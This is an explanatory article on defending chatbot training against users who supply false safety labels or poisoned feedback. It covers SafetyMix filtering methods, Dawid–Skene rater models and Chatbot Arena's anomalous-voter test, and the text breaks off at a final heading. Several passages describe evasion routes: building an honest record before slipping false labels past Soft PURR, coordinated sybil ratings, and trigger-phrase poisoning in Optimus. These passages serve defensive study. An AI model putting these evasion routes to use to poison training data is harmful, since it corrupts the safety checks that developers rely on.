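Two stages remain after the training set has been cleaned. A fourth classifier learns from the cleaned training set and checks the validation set, the separate messages used to decide when to stop training, because trolls supplied labels there too. A fifth classifier then learns from both cleaned sets, and its error rate is used to judge the filtering. A bad filter can therefore do damage in two ways, by leaving false labels in the training data and by causing training to stop at the wrong point.

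### Methods that judge each message

Per-example removal drops a message when its trust score is too low, and per-example flipping reverses its label instead. Because there are only two labels, flipping replaces the user's label with the classifier's wherever the two clearly differ, so the final model also learns the classifier's mistakes.

Soft bootstrapping removes nothing and adjusts the target during training. The method comes from image recognition, where Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, proposed replacing each label with a blend of the label and the model's current prediction. With the usual minus sign, the training error for one example is

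L = −Σ_k [β t_k + (1 − β) q_k] log q_k,

where t_k is 1 for the label the user chose and 0 for the other, q_k is the model's current probability for label k, and β sets how far training trusts the user. If a user labels a message safe, the model gives safe a probability of 10%, and β is 0.8, the target for safe becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 instead of 1.

The formula can be split into two parts:

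L = β × (ordinary error on the user's label) + (1 − β) × (entropy of the model's prediction).

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is. It is highest when both labels have a probability of 50% and falls to zero when the model is certain. Soft bootstrapping therefore reduces the influence of all labels equally and rewards the model for confident predictions, whether or not they are correct. Reed and colleagues warn that too much scepticism about labels could produce a "delusional agent".

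In the example above, ordinary training would push the model towards safe with a force of 0.90, measured as the slope of the error against the model's raw score. Soft bootstrapping reduces the force to 0.68, so a label that contradicts a fairly confident prediction keeps about three-quarters of its influence. A much lower β would weaken false labels more, but also correct labels on difficult messages. *L2B* (2022), a later paper on noisy labels, criticises the method because researchers choose β by hand and apply the same value to every example. In its tests, even similar values such as 0.6 and 0.8 behaved differently as the amount of noise changed.

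### Methods that judge the user

Per-user removal discards everything from a user whose labels disagree with the cross-validated predictions too often. Several disagreements that are each weak evidence can then add up to strong evidence against the user.

For example, suppose the prediction contradicts 20% of correct labels and 80% of false ones. A per-example filter would remove a fifth of the honest labels and miss a fifth of the false ones. Now suppose a per-user filter removes anyone with more than half their labels in dispute, and that the classifier's mistakes are independent of each other. The probabilities for an honest user and for a troll who reverses every label would be:

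| Labels per user | Chance of removing the honest user | Chance of removing the troll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 97% |

With ten labels, the filter rarely misclassifies these two people. It does worse with a troll who lies half the time. The prediction contradicts half of that troll's labels on average, and the filter removes the troll only 38% of the time. Otherwise it keeps all of the troll's lies, and when it removes the troll, it also discards the true labels.

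Ju and colleagues also tried combining per-user and per-example removal. This method drops all data from suspicious users and also drops suspicious messages from the remaining users. If a troll passes the user test, the method can still remove the troll's labels that the classifier most strongly contradicts.

Their other compromise is Soft PURR, short for soft per-user robust removal. It removes single messages, but the score for each message also depends on the user's other messages. If s_ui is the trust score of label i from user u, and the user has supplied n labels, the adjusted score can be written as

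T_ui = (1 − α) s_ui + α × (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} s_uj.

The second term is the average score of the user's other labels, and α sets how much that average counts. Suppose a doubtful label scores 0.4 and α is 0.5. If the user's other labels average 0.85, the adjusted score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.625. If they average 0.15, it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.275. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps the label in the first case and removes it in the second. A filter that used only the label's own score would remove it in both cases.

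Soft PURR can also keep good labels that come from bad users. If a label scores 0.95 and the user's other labels average 0.15, the adjusted score is 0.55 and the label is kept. A label that scores 0.05 is removed even if the user's other labels average 0.85, because its adjusted score is 0.45.

The same arithmetic lets a user get a false label through by first building a record of honest ones. If a user's nine honest labels average 0.9, a false label that scores 0.15 gets an adjusted score of 0.525 and passes the filter, though it would easily have failed on its own. None of the six simulated trolls tries this, so SafetyMix doesn't measure how much damage it would do.

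The paper is inconsistent about α. It says that α = 0 gives per-example filtering, but its printed formula does not reduce to the label's own score at that value. The version given here follows the statement about α = 0. Meta AI's technical report on BlenderBot 3 also agrees with that statement, describing Soft PURR as a label's own score plus α times the sum of the user's other scores. Anyone who reimplements the method should check which term α multiplies.

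They should also check whether it uses a sum or an average. The choice hardly matters in SafetyMix, because everyone has about ten messages. But on a public chatbot, with scores between 0 and 1, a sum would favor users with more labels. A troll whose 50 other labels average 0.2 would get 10, while a helper whose nine other labels average 0.9 would get only 8.1, so the troll would look more trustworthy. Averaging avoids this, as does rescaling the scores so that doubtful labels count as negative.

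### Which methods reduced errors

The BlenderBot 3 report from Meta AI summarises the error rates as follows. "Perfect removal" means the researchers knew who the trolls were and discarded all their data, which no real developer could do.

| Method | Everyone a helper | Half the users trolls |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% |
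| Per-example flipping | 6% | 23% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% |
| Per-user and per-example removal combined | 5% | 12% |

The trolls raised the error rate from 4% to 31%. Perfect removal of the trolls still left it at 8%, probably because discarding half the users also halves the training data. Filtering could therefore reduce the error rate by at most 23 percentage points. The combined method reduced it by 19 points, Soft PURR by 16, and per-example removal by 12.

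Ju and colleagues conclude that user-based methods work best, but the table supports only the narrower claim that information about the user helps a developer interpret a doubtful label. Per-user removal by itself, which uses the same information, was worse than per-example removal and no better than flipping. The two successful methods both judge messages as well as users.

Keeping or removing all of a user's labels together ignores evidence about individual labels. If per-user removal narrowly misses a troll, it keeps ten labels from that person, including some that its classifier marked as almost certainly false. The combined method would remove those. Soft PURR can also keep a good label from someone whose record is poor.

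Filters can also increase errors when every user is honest. Flipping and per-user removal both raised the error rate from 4% to 6%. All the labels in that setting were correct, so the increase must have come from losing or corrupting some of them. Soft PURR and soft bootstrapping caused no measurable increase at this level of rounding.

Whether these methods reduce error on average depends on how often trolls appear. If each batch of feedback comes either from helpers alone or from an equal mix of helpers and trolls, the combined method adds 1 point of error in the first case and removes 19 in the second. It therefore reduces average error if more than one batch in 20 contains trolls. Per-user removal adds 2 points and removes 8, so it reduces average error only if more than one batch in five contains trolls. These thresholds are rough, because the published error rates are whole numbers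 and the proportion of trolls among a real chatbot's users would usually be between zero and a half.

### The gaslight troll

Per-user removal raised the error rate from 21% with no filter to 38% against gaslight trolls, who send only adversarial unsafe messages and label them all safe. This happened even though the filter's precision was perfect, meaning that everything it removed came from a troll.

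Gaslight trolls are probably hard to catch because they send only unsafe messages that crowdworkers wrote to fool a classifier into calling them safe. The trolls also label these messages safe, so the checking classifier is likely to agree with them, and each agreement improves their record. Master trolls also send difficult messages, but some are harmless small talk, such as "I have two dogs", and a classifier can easily detect that the trolls have falsely labeled these as unsafe.

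This would explain why the filter missed trolls, but not why the classifier got worse. The filter's precision was perfect, so the classifier can't have got worse because helpers were removed. Several other explanations are possible, and the precision and error figures aren't enough to tell which is right.

One possible explanation is a change in the balance of labels. Every example from a gaslight troll is labeled safe, so removing a few of these users changes the ratio of safe to unsafe labels. With only 200 examples, that could noticeably shift the point at which the classifier calls a message unsafe. The procedure also cleans the validation set separately, and this cleaning may have gone badly even though precision in the training set was perfect. A badly cleaned validation set could cause training to stop at a poor version of the classifier. The filter may also have removed the trolls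 whose messages were most obviously unsafe and kept the subtler ones, though this would be more likely to produce a small benefit than a large loss. Chance may have contributed as well, since classifiers trained on so few examples can vary considerably between runs.

Whatever the cause, a developer who reviewed every removed account would have found no mistakes and still ended up with nearly twice the error rate. Precision doesn't measure the lies that remain or how the removals affect the final model, so the developer also has to test that model on labels known to be correct.

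If the 31% and 23% in the summary are simple averages over the six troll types, per-user removal lowered the error rate for the five types other than gaslight trolls from about 33% to 20%. That would be a respectable result, close to per-example removal's overall average. Whether to use per-user removal would then depend largely on whether a developer expects users who behave like gaslight trolls.

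Liu and colleagues found real users who praised chatbots for complying with forbidden requests. These users may have been sincere, but they too attached positive labels to harmful material.

### The test on BlenderBot 3 messages

Ju and colleagues also tried their methods on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3. They report that user-based methods were again more accurate than methods that looked at each message separately.

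Since these users had not labelled their messages, the methods had to detect bad messages instead of false labels. A user's history helps, because Meta AI found in the early deployment data that people who had written one unsafe message were more likely than others to write more. A borderline remark from someone who has sent five insults is more likely to be an insult than the same remark from someone who has always been friendly.

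The later analysis of this deployment showed that rudeness does not reliably predict false ratings, so a method that does well on this test may still miss users who rate dishonestly.

The sample was also small. In a separate evaluation, crowdworkers judged 31% of people's messages to BlenderBot 3 to be bad. If the share was the same here, the sample contained about 160 bad messages, and sampling error alone could make an estimate of the share a method catches wrong by as much as 8 percentage points. The uncertainty is larger still because messages from the same user are not independent. The test therefore gives some support to using a person's history to find abusive messages, but almost none to the ranking of methods for finding false ratings.

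### From simulated users to real ratings

SafetyMix is useful because it lets researchers change one thing at a time, but this control also makes its simulated users more predictable than real ones. Each simulated user follows a single rule and supplies about the same number of messages. On a public chatbot, most people leave very few ratings, and some behave well in one conversation and badly in the next.

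SafetyMix also fills each simulated helper's record from a large pool, so a helper's ten messages need not share a subject or style. A real person may ask about the same unusual subject every day, and if the classifier misjudges that subject, its output will repeatedly conflict with that person's labels. The chance of removing an honest user with ten labels could then be far higher than the 0.6% in the earlier example, which assumed independent mistakes.

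The benchmark's task is also relatively easy. When all the users were helpers, the classifier had a 4% error rate, so its predictions could serve as a good check on users. Some of that accuracy may come from how Dinan and colleagues assembled the messages. All the safe ones are small talk from a single earlier project, so a classifier can do well by recognising small talk without learning much about offence. Judging whether an answer is good is harder. The reward model that Xu and colleagues trained on real users' ratings was wrong on about 19% of test messages, so honest users will often disagree with a checker like that.

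SafetyMix also used a single family of classifiers both to check the labels and to learn from the ones that passed. If those classifiers consistently miss certain kinds of false labels, the filter keeps them and the final model learns them. Using a different model for the check, or paying people to label a small trusted sample, might prevent this. The published comparison doesn't show how much either would help.

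No independent team appears to have repeated the SafetyMix experiments. The closest follow-up came from Xu and colleagues, a largely overlapping group at Meta, who applied per-user removal to the real ratings and gained 1.3 points of accuracy on good and bad answers. They also tested the reward model on the standard messages from Dinan and colleagues, which SafetyMix had used too. The filter barely raised the model's accuracy at sorting safe messages from unsafe ones, from 79.4% to 79.7%.

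Adding the filtered ratings to crowdworkers' judgements even seemed to reduce accuracy on that test, from 90.4% with the judgements alone to 87.6% with both. The comparison is not entirely fair to the filter, since users had rated answers for relevance and sense as well as safety, so a reward model trained on their ratings could not specialise in safety. Still, little of the improvement in SafetyMix carried over when users had few ratings each and the developer did not control who was lying. Xu and colleagues did not try the two best performers in SafetyMix, the combined method and Soft PURR, on the ratings, so neither has a published result on real feedback from that deployment.

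Some later work has returned to judging messages. *Optimus* (2025) presents a defence for chatbots that developers periodically retrain on recent conversations. In one of its tests, attackers used language models to pose as ordinary users and hold toxic conversations, some of them designed to evade toxicity filters. The attackers tried to make the chatbot toxic either in general or only when a user typed a particular phrase. A classifier based on a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests reduced the rate of toxic replies, averaged over five trials, to nearly zero and outperformed an earlier multi-level filter.

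This result suggests that a developer may not need a user's history when the harmful material appears in the text and the classifier is good enough. It applies less to ratings, because the attackers in *Optimus* had to put toxic language into the training data to succeed, while a user who gives a false thumbs-up to a wrong but polite answer leaves no toxic text for a classifier to find.

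## Inferring each rater's reliability from shared items

If several people have rated the same answer, a developer can compare their ratings with one another and ignore the text.

A developer could count each rater's mistakes using the true labels, or work out the most likely labels using each rater's error rates, but starts with neither. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) tackled this problem for patient records, which contain errors that nobody can check against the truth. Its model estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together. Statisticians still use it, and *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes several later models built on it.

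### The model and how to fit it

Suppose users label messages as safe or unsafe. The model has one number, p, for the share of messages that are unsafe. For each user u, it also has a_u, the chance that the user labels a safe message safe, and b_u, the chance that they label an unsafe message unsafe. The simulated users in SafetyMix have the same two numbers, but the researchers chose those values, whereas here the developer has to estimate them.

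The model assumes that users make their mistakes independently. The chance of seeing a particular set of labels on message i is then

P(labels on i) = p A_i + (1 − p) B_i.

A_i is the chance of those labels if the message is unsafe. It is the product of b_u for every user who said "unsafe" and 1 − b_u for every user who said "safe". B_i is the chance of the same labels if the message is safe, which is the product of 1 − a_u for every user who said "unsafe" and a_u for every user who said "safe". Neither product includes users who did not rate the message. The best estimates of p, a_u and b_u are the values that maximize the joint probability of the labels on all the messages.

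No simple formula gives those values, so Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximization (EM), a method that alternates between two estimates:

1. Give each message a starting probability of being unsafe, μ_i, equal to the share of its raters who called it unsafe.
2. Treat these probabilities as true and estimate the users. Set p to the average of μ_i. With y_ui = 1 if user u called message i unsafe and 0 if they called it safe, set b_u = Σ μ_i y_ui / Σ μ_i and a_u = Σ (1 − μ_i)(1 − y_ui) / Σ (1 − μ_i), summing over the messages that the user rated.
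3. Treat the users' error rates as true and update each message: μ_i = p A_i / (p A_i + (1 − p) B_i).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 2 counts mistakes in fractions. Suppose a user has rated ten messages and called four of them unsafe. The current probabilities that those four are unsafe are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, which add up to 2.6, and the probabilities for the other six add up to 0.4. The ten messages therefore count as 3 unsafe and 7 safe. The user caught 2.6 of the 3, so b_u is 0.87, and correctly passed 5.6 of the 7, so a_u is 0.8.

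Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". It improves its solution steadily, but it can stop at a local optimum instead of the best solution overall. Its estimates also tend to be too extreme for users with few labels. Pullin and colleagues note that it often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1. If a user has rated three unsafe messages and caught all three, b_u becomes 1, and the method then gives any message that user rates "safe" zero probability of being unsafe, whatever everyone else said. Pullin and colleagues' software avoids this by starting each user with the equivalent of eight imaginary ratings of each kind of message, 60% of them correct. The user who caught all three unsafe messages then gets an estimate of about 71%.

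### A helper against two liars

Suppose 30% of messages are unsafe. A helper who is right 90% of the time says a message is unsafe, and two consistent liars, who are right only 10% of the time, say it is safe. A majority vote would label the message safe.

The model reaches the opposite answer. If the message is unsafe, the chance of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, because each liar calls an unsafe message safe 90% of the time. If it is safe, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The probability that the message is unsafe is therefore

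(0.3 × 0.729) / (0.3 × 0.729 + 0.7 × 0.001) ≈ 99.7%.

In effect, the liars have cast two more votes for "unsafe". The calculation assumes their error rates are known, but in practice the developer would have to estimate those rates from other messages, where more helpers voted and the same liars were outvoted.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote. A message's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between its chance of being unsafe and its chance of being safe. They start at ln(p/(1 − p)). Each "unsafe" from user u adds ln(b_u/(1 − a_u)), and each "safe" adds ln((1 − b_u)/a_u). In the example, the log-odds start at −0.85 and each of the three users adds 2.20, which gives 5.74, or a 99.7% chance that the message is unsafe.

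If a user is equally accurate on safe and unsafe messages, the weight of their vote depends only on c, the share of labels they get right. The weight is ln(c/(1 − c)), which is 2.2 for a user who is right 90% of the time, 1.1 at 75% and 0.4 at 60%. One user at 90% therefore counts as much as two at 75%. Below 50% the weight is negative, so the model counts each of the user's labels as evidence for the opposite label, without needing a separate rule.

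Many users are more accurate on one kind of item than the other. Someone who says "unsafe" only when certain might label 99% of safe items correctly (a = 0.99) but only 30% of unsafe ones (b = 0.3). An "unsafe" from this person adds 3.4 to the log-odds, which is very strong evidence, while a "safe" subtracts only 0.35. A single trust score would give both labels the same weight.

### Random clickers and spammer scores

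A user who clicks at random has a = b = 0.5. Adding that user to the example multiplies both 0.729 and 0.001 by 0.5, so the answer stays at 99.7%. A user who labels 80% of messages "unsafe" regardless of content also leaves the answer unchanged, because b = 0.8 and a = 0.2 give a weight of ln(0.8/0.8) = 0. Any user for whom a + b = 1 adds no information, because each of their labels is equally likely whether the message is safe or not.

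Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, turn this into a score for each rater:

S = (a + b − 1)².

A spammer here is someone who labels without regard to the item, perhaps a bot or a person who has not understood the task. Spammers score near 0 and a perfect rater scores 1. A rater who always lies also scores 1, because squaring removes the sign. The score therefore measures how informative a person's labels are and should not be used alone to judge honesty.

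Inferring reliability from shared items catches people whom a simple count of mistakes would miss, such as the safe troll in SafetyMix, who labels everything safe and so scores zero on that count.

Raykar and Yu also built the score into an extended version of EM that drops spammers as it runs. In a simulation with five good raters, 100 spammers and 100 items, it identified almost 90% of the spammers, while ordinary EM with a fixed cut-off found about 40%. Ordinary EM already gives spammers very little weight, so removing them made the final labels only slightly more accurate, though it matters more when raters are paid.

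### How much it improves on a vote

Results with real people are uneven. Raykar and Yu compared EM with majority voting on four tasks with known answers. The table gives the share of items each method labelled correctly.

| Task | Raters per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling two species of bird apart | 39 | 76% | 90% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 92% | 93% |
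| Putting two events in order | 10 | 94% | 94% |
| Judging whether a headline is positive or negative | 10 | 80% | 86% |

The bird task suited the model best. Every rater labelled all 108 pictures, and the extended algorithm classed 11 of the 39 raters as spammers. The model had little left to correct on tasks where the vote of ten people was already right more than 90% of the time.

The raters in these tasks were paid and mostly had no reason to lie. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool that included some adversarial annotators, with three, five or seven votes on each item. Dawid and Skene's method beat majority voting by 6 to 7 percentage points, compared with 3.0 to 3.5 points without adversaries. It also did 3.9 to 7.0 points better than a rule that gave each annotator a single reliability weight, because it estimated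 the different kinds of error separately.

The advantage can disappear when there is little data. In Raykar and Yu's simulations, all the methods produced about equally accurate labels when each rater had labeled only a few items, and majority voting did best when one of the two labels was rare. Rare labels are normal in safety work. If 1% of messages are unsafe, a user who rates 20 of them will usually have seen no unsafe messages, so the developer will have no data for estimating that user's b.

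### Ilagan's diligent and lazy trolls

*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) tested this approach on chatbot trolls, as an alternative to the cross-validated trust scores of Ju and colleagues. The idea came from automated essay scoring, where several people grade each training essay and a statistical model corrects for strict and lenient graders. Ilagan used latent class analysis, which sorts messages into two clusters based only on who gave them which label. With two labels, it is essentially Dawid and Skene's model, except that the clusters have no names, so the developer has to decide which one is "safe". Ilagan assumed it was the larger one.

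Each simulated run took 200 messages from Dinan and colleagues' safety dataset and gave each message to five of 50 simulated users, so each user labelled about 20. Either half or 90% of the users were trolls, who corrupted either 80% or 95% of their labels. To corrupt a label, "diligent" trolls reversed it and "lazy" trolls chose one at random. The remaining users, called helpers, mislabelled 5% of their messages. Either 10% or 30% of the messages were unsafe. Combining these settings gave 16 scenarios.

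One experiment measured how many labels latent class analysis recovered, with 500 runs per scenario. Another trained a safety classifier on the recovered labels and tested it on 1,000 messages, with only five runs per scenario because training was slow. Both showed the same trends. When 90% of users were diligent trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, latent class analysis was highly accurate and always beat majority voting. When 90% were lazy trolls who corrupted labels at the same rate, it was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than majority voting.

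The model's weights explain why the lazy trolls did more harm. The table gives the weights for each kind of user in Ilagan's simulations, assuming the developer has estimated the users' error rates correctly.

| User | Correct labels | Log-odds weight | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 95% | +2.94 | 0.81 |
| Diligent troll, 95% corrupted | 5% | −2.94 | 0.81 |
| Diligent troll, 80% corrupted | 20% | −1.39 | 0.36 |
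| Lazy troll, 80% corrupted | 60% | +0.41 | 0.04 |
| Lazy troll, 95% corrupted | 52.5% | +0.10 | 0.0025 |

A troll who reverses 95% of labels is exactly as informative as a helper, but a lazy troll who corrupts 95% supplies almost no information. When 45 of the 50 users are lazy trolls, about 58% of messages reach no helper. If 30% of messages are unsafe in that scenario, even a developer who knew every user's error rates would recover only about 81% of labels, compared with 70% from labelling everything "safe". The model also has to estimate the error rates from labels that are mostly noise, so its two clusters may have little to do with safety.

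The success against diligent trolls needs some qualification, because majority voting was a weak baseline. When 90% of users reverse nearly everything, a vote gets only about 2% of messages right. But a developer who shared Ilagan's assumption that most messages are safe would notice that most had been voted unsafe, and could get about 98% accuracy without a model by reversing every result. Most of the success in that scenario therefore comes from the assumption. The model is more useful when half the users are diligent trolls, because the votes then cancel out and only a method that tells the two groups apart can recover the labels.

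Ilagan lacked the computing power to run the cross-validation method for comparison. Ilagan argues that a large and consistent group of trolls would mislead cross-validation too, because it also relies on agreement among users. That is plausible but untested, and how the two methods compare with fewer trolls is unknown.

### Which group is telling the truth?

Labels alone can show that users fall into two opposing groups, but not which group is honest. Suppose we reverse the assumptions in the example of the helper and the two liars, so that 70% of messages are unsafe, the "helper" is right 10% of the time and the "liars" are right 90% of the time. The three labels have the same probability as before, 0.2194, but the message now has a 0.3% chance of being unsafe instead of 99.7%. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004)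 shows that this symmetry is built into such models. More data doesn't remove it, so the developer has to add an outside fact or assumption.

The usual assumption is that raters are right more often than wrong. Swartz and colleagues propose several versions of this assumption for medical diagnosis, where it is reasonable. Starting EM from a majority vote and adding imaginary ratings, as Pullin and colleagues' software does, both similarly favour the solution in which most users are accurate. That solution is wrong if most users are diligent trolls.

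Ilagan's assumption relies on the chatbot instead. A decent chatbot should produce safe replies more than half the time, even if most of its raters are trolls. The assumption can still fail in a small batch. If 30% of messages are unsafe, a batch of five has a 16% chance of containing more unsafe messages than safe ones. The assumption can also fail when the developer studies a selected group of messages. In adversarial conversations with BlenderBot 3, for example, crowdworkers called only 46% of the human messages good. A developer who assumed the larger cluster was good would have reversed every label.

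### Using a few trusted labels

The developer can break the tie more safely by labeling some items personally. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) prove in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that this can work even when most raters are dishonest, collude and know how the honest ones behave. Their method aims to find the top fraction β of items and needs only a fraction α of raters to be reliable.

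Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are good, so they should form one large cluster. Liars can also form clusters by copying the honest pattern of ratings onto a shuffled list of items. But if a fraction α of raters is reliable, at most 1/α separate clusters can be as large as the honest one, or ten if α is 10%. The developer then compares each cluster's choices with a few trusted ratings and keeps the cluster that fits best. The developer should collect the trusted ratings last, so that the liars can't adapt to them.

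Finding the clusters is harder, because two raters almost never rate the same item. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore treat the ratings as a huge, mostly empty table and fill it in, requiring its rows to follow only a few distinct patterns. They also fix how many items each row may mark as good. Otherwise, when good items are rare, a spammer who gave half the items the top rating would gain more influence than honest raters who praised only a few.

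The amount of work per person does not grow with the number of raters or items, provided the two grow together. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the developer needs about 1/(βε²) ratings and each rater about 1/(βα³ε⁴), where ε is the loss of quality the developer will accept. With α and β at 0.5 and ε at 0.1, that is 200 ratings for the developer and 160,000 for each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say that raters probably need fewer ratings than this, and they hope for a bound closer to 140 before constants. The theorem shows that a few trusted labels can overcome a dishonest majority, but it doesn't provide a practical method for a chatbot.

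Adding trusted labels to Dawid and Skene's method is simple. Raykar and Yu fix μ_i at the true value for items whose labels are known and let EM estimate the rest. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) similarly used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates of each model's error rates after two language models had classified code comments.

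### Users who behave differently on different items

The basic model assumes that each user has the same error rates on every message. A user who rates honestly except on one subject breaks that assumption. Suppose three such users have earned an estimated accuracy of 90% and then call an unsafe message on their chosen subject safe. Two helpers, also at 90%, call it unsafe. With a 30% prior that the message is unsafe, the model lowers that probability to about 5%. The error arises because the model treats the three coordinated false ratings as independent and reliable, and sybil accounts make it easy to add more of them.

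Trusted labels help with a subject only if some of them cover it. If a subject accounts for 1% of messages, a random sample of 100 trusted labels has a 37% chance of missing it. The developer could estimate each user's error rate separately for each subject, but would then need many more ratings from each user.

Honest users' accuracy also varies, because some items are harder than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension, GLAD, that gives each rater an ability α and each item an ease β, and sets the chance of a correct label to 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). A rater with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with ease 1 and 55% of the time on one with ease 0.1. Mistakes on hard items therefore lower a rater's estimated ability less than mistakes on easy ones, but GLAD doesn't help when an answer fools everyone.

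### Why private chats rarely provide overlap

All of these methods need several people to rate the same items, but a private conversation normally has only one rater. With one label per message, we can measure how often a user says "unsafe" but not whether they are right. Suppose 30% of messages are unsafe and a user labels 34% of all messages unsafe. Let a and b be the probabilities that the user labels safe and unsafe messages correctly. The 34% rate fits a helpful user with a = b = 0.9, a user who clicks at random with a = 0.66 and b = 0.34, and a user who does worse than chance with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2.

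Companies that pay annotators can give the same item to several people. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for instance, applies this kind of estimation to preference data with conflicting judgements from multiple annotators. A developer would have to show ordinary users other people's conversations to get the same overlap from them.

Ilagan acknowledges that showing users' conversations to strangers raises privacy concerns. People discuss their health, work and families with chatbots, and removing names does not always hide who is speaking. The developer would need users' permission, and the people who refused might differ from those who agreed. The strangers would also see abuse. In Ilagan's simulations, a user who labelled 20 messages saw between two and six unsafe ones on average.

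Rating also takes effort. Collecting five ratings per message requires five times as many labels as collecting one, and Ilagan's 20 labels per user is far more than people usually volunteered in a conversation with BlenderBot 3. The software Ilagan used also requires at least twice as many messages as users. Each user must have given both labels at least once, so anyone who has rated only one message or only ever pressed thumbs-up has to be left out.

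Even good data from such a task might not apply to ordinary chats. Like Meta's crowdworkers, the raters would lack the original user's context. A troll who realises that the shared items are a test can also answer them honestly and keep lying elsewhere.

A classifier can replace some of the missing overlap. Raykar and Yu show how to train one within the EM loop, so that each message gets its own starting probability based on its content instead of the general share p. A single label can then count for or against the user who gave it, because the classifier acts as another rater. However, this brings back the risk that cross-validation poses to helpers who often discuss unusual subjects.

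## Chatbot Arena: statistical tests for abnormal voters

Two people chatting privately with a bot almost never rate the same answer, but thousands of people compare the same two models on the website Chatbot Arena. The site's operators can therefore check a voter's choices against those of everyone else who compared those models, without showing anyone another person's conversation.

The research group LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works. A visitor types a prompt and reads two answers, marked Model A and Model B. They can continue the conversation before voting for one, declaring a tie or rejecting both. The site chooses the models and doesn't reveal their names until after the vote.

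Arena uses the votes first of all to rank models. It fits the Bradley–Terry formula to whole models instead of single answers, so each model gets one score, and a public leaderboard lists the models in order. A high place is valuable publicity for an AI company, which gives people a reason to cheat. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three votes per user.

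### How the votes reach training

Each vote for one answer over another is also a preference pair, the usual training data for a reward model. The platform has released such pairs since early on. Users had to accept terms that allowed publication, and Chiang and colleagues planned to release more than 100,000 votes. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) used an earlier public set of 55,000 votes covering 64 models.

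AI companies also get data directly. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, offered companies that tested unreleased models up to 20% of the votes, and promised early access to data for those who wanted to improve their models. Arena (2026) still shares conversations from such tests with the companies "to help them improve their models".

These documents show that Arena supplies data for improving models, but they don't name a model that a company trained on the votes. Other evidence suggests that companies may have done so. In April 2025, LMArena complained that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to a summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of the platform, a model trained on a mix containing 70% Arena data beat its baseline by 112% on ArenaHard, a benchmark whose results closely track Arena's.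 That figure is for Arena data in general, and the prompts may have helped more than the votes.

### From one vote to a p-value

Chiang and colleagues call their test a first step towards finding anomalous users. It compares each of a user's votes with past votes on the same pair of models. Suppose 1,000 people have compared models A and B, and 40 of them preferred B. If a new user also prefers B, the vote gets the p-value

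p = (1 + 40) / (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.04.

A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this unusual if the user votes as past users did. It equals one plus the number of past votes at least as favourable to model B as the new vote, divided by one plus the total number of past votes on the same pair of models. Adding one to each count includes the new vote itself and keeps p above zero.

One unusual vote means little, so the test adds up a user's votes by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in the 1920s. After j votes, the statistic is

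M = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_j).

Small p-values make M large. Take a user whose first five votes have p-values of 0.04, 0.10, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.05:

M = 6.44 + 4.61 + 7.82 + 2.41 + 5.99 ≈ 27.3.

If the user votes like everyone else, M should exceed 18.3 after five votes no more than 5% of the time, based on the chi-squared distribution with 2j = 10 degrees of freedom. About one in 420 such users would have an M of at least 27.3, although none of the five votes was extraordinary by itself.

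The platform's stricter version checks each user at five random points between their first and hundredth votes, so that nobody can plan around the checks. Each check could raise a false alarm, so the test divides the permitted error rate, α, by five. With α at 5%, this raises the cutoff after five votes from 18.3 to 23.2, which the user in the example still exceeds. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, adopted the same procedure.

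### Why the test misses some odd voters

Fisher's method assumes that p-values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A vote between two answers has only a few possible outcomes, and this makes the test more cautious than its cutoffs suggest. In the formula, a vote for A always gets a p-value of 1 and adds nothing to M. Suppose 30% of past voters preferred B and there are no ties. Different users would then add the following amounts to M:

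| User | Average added per vote |
|---|---|
| Votes like past users | 0.7 |
| Picks A or B at random | 1.2 |
| Always picks B | 2.4 |

The cutoff rises by about 3 with each early vote and by a little over 2 with each later one. Honest users' scores fall far below it, as they should, but on a pair like this, so do the scores of people who click at random, and collecting more of their votes makes the test less likely to flag them. The test is much better at catching a user who keeps choosing answers that hardly anyone else likes. If only 10% of past voters preferred B, someone who always picked B would exceed the stricter cutoff after six votes.

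As printed, the formula also detects unusual votes in only one direction. A fuller version would repeat the test with A and B swapped and adjust the cutoff for the extra chance of a false alarm.

### How many anomalous users it caught

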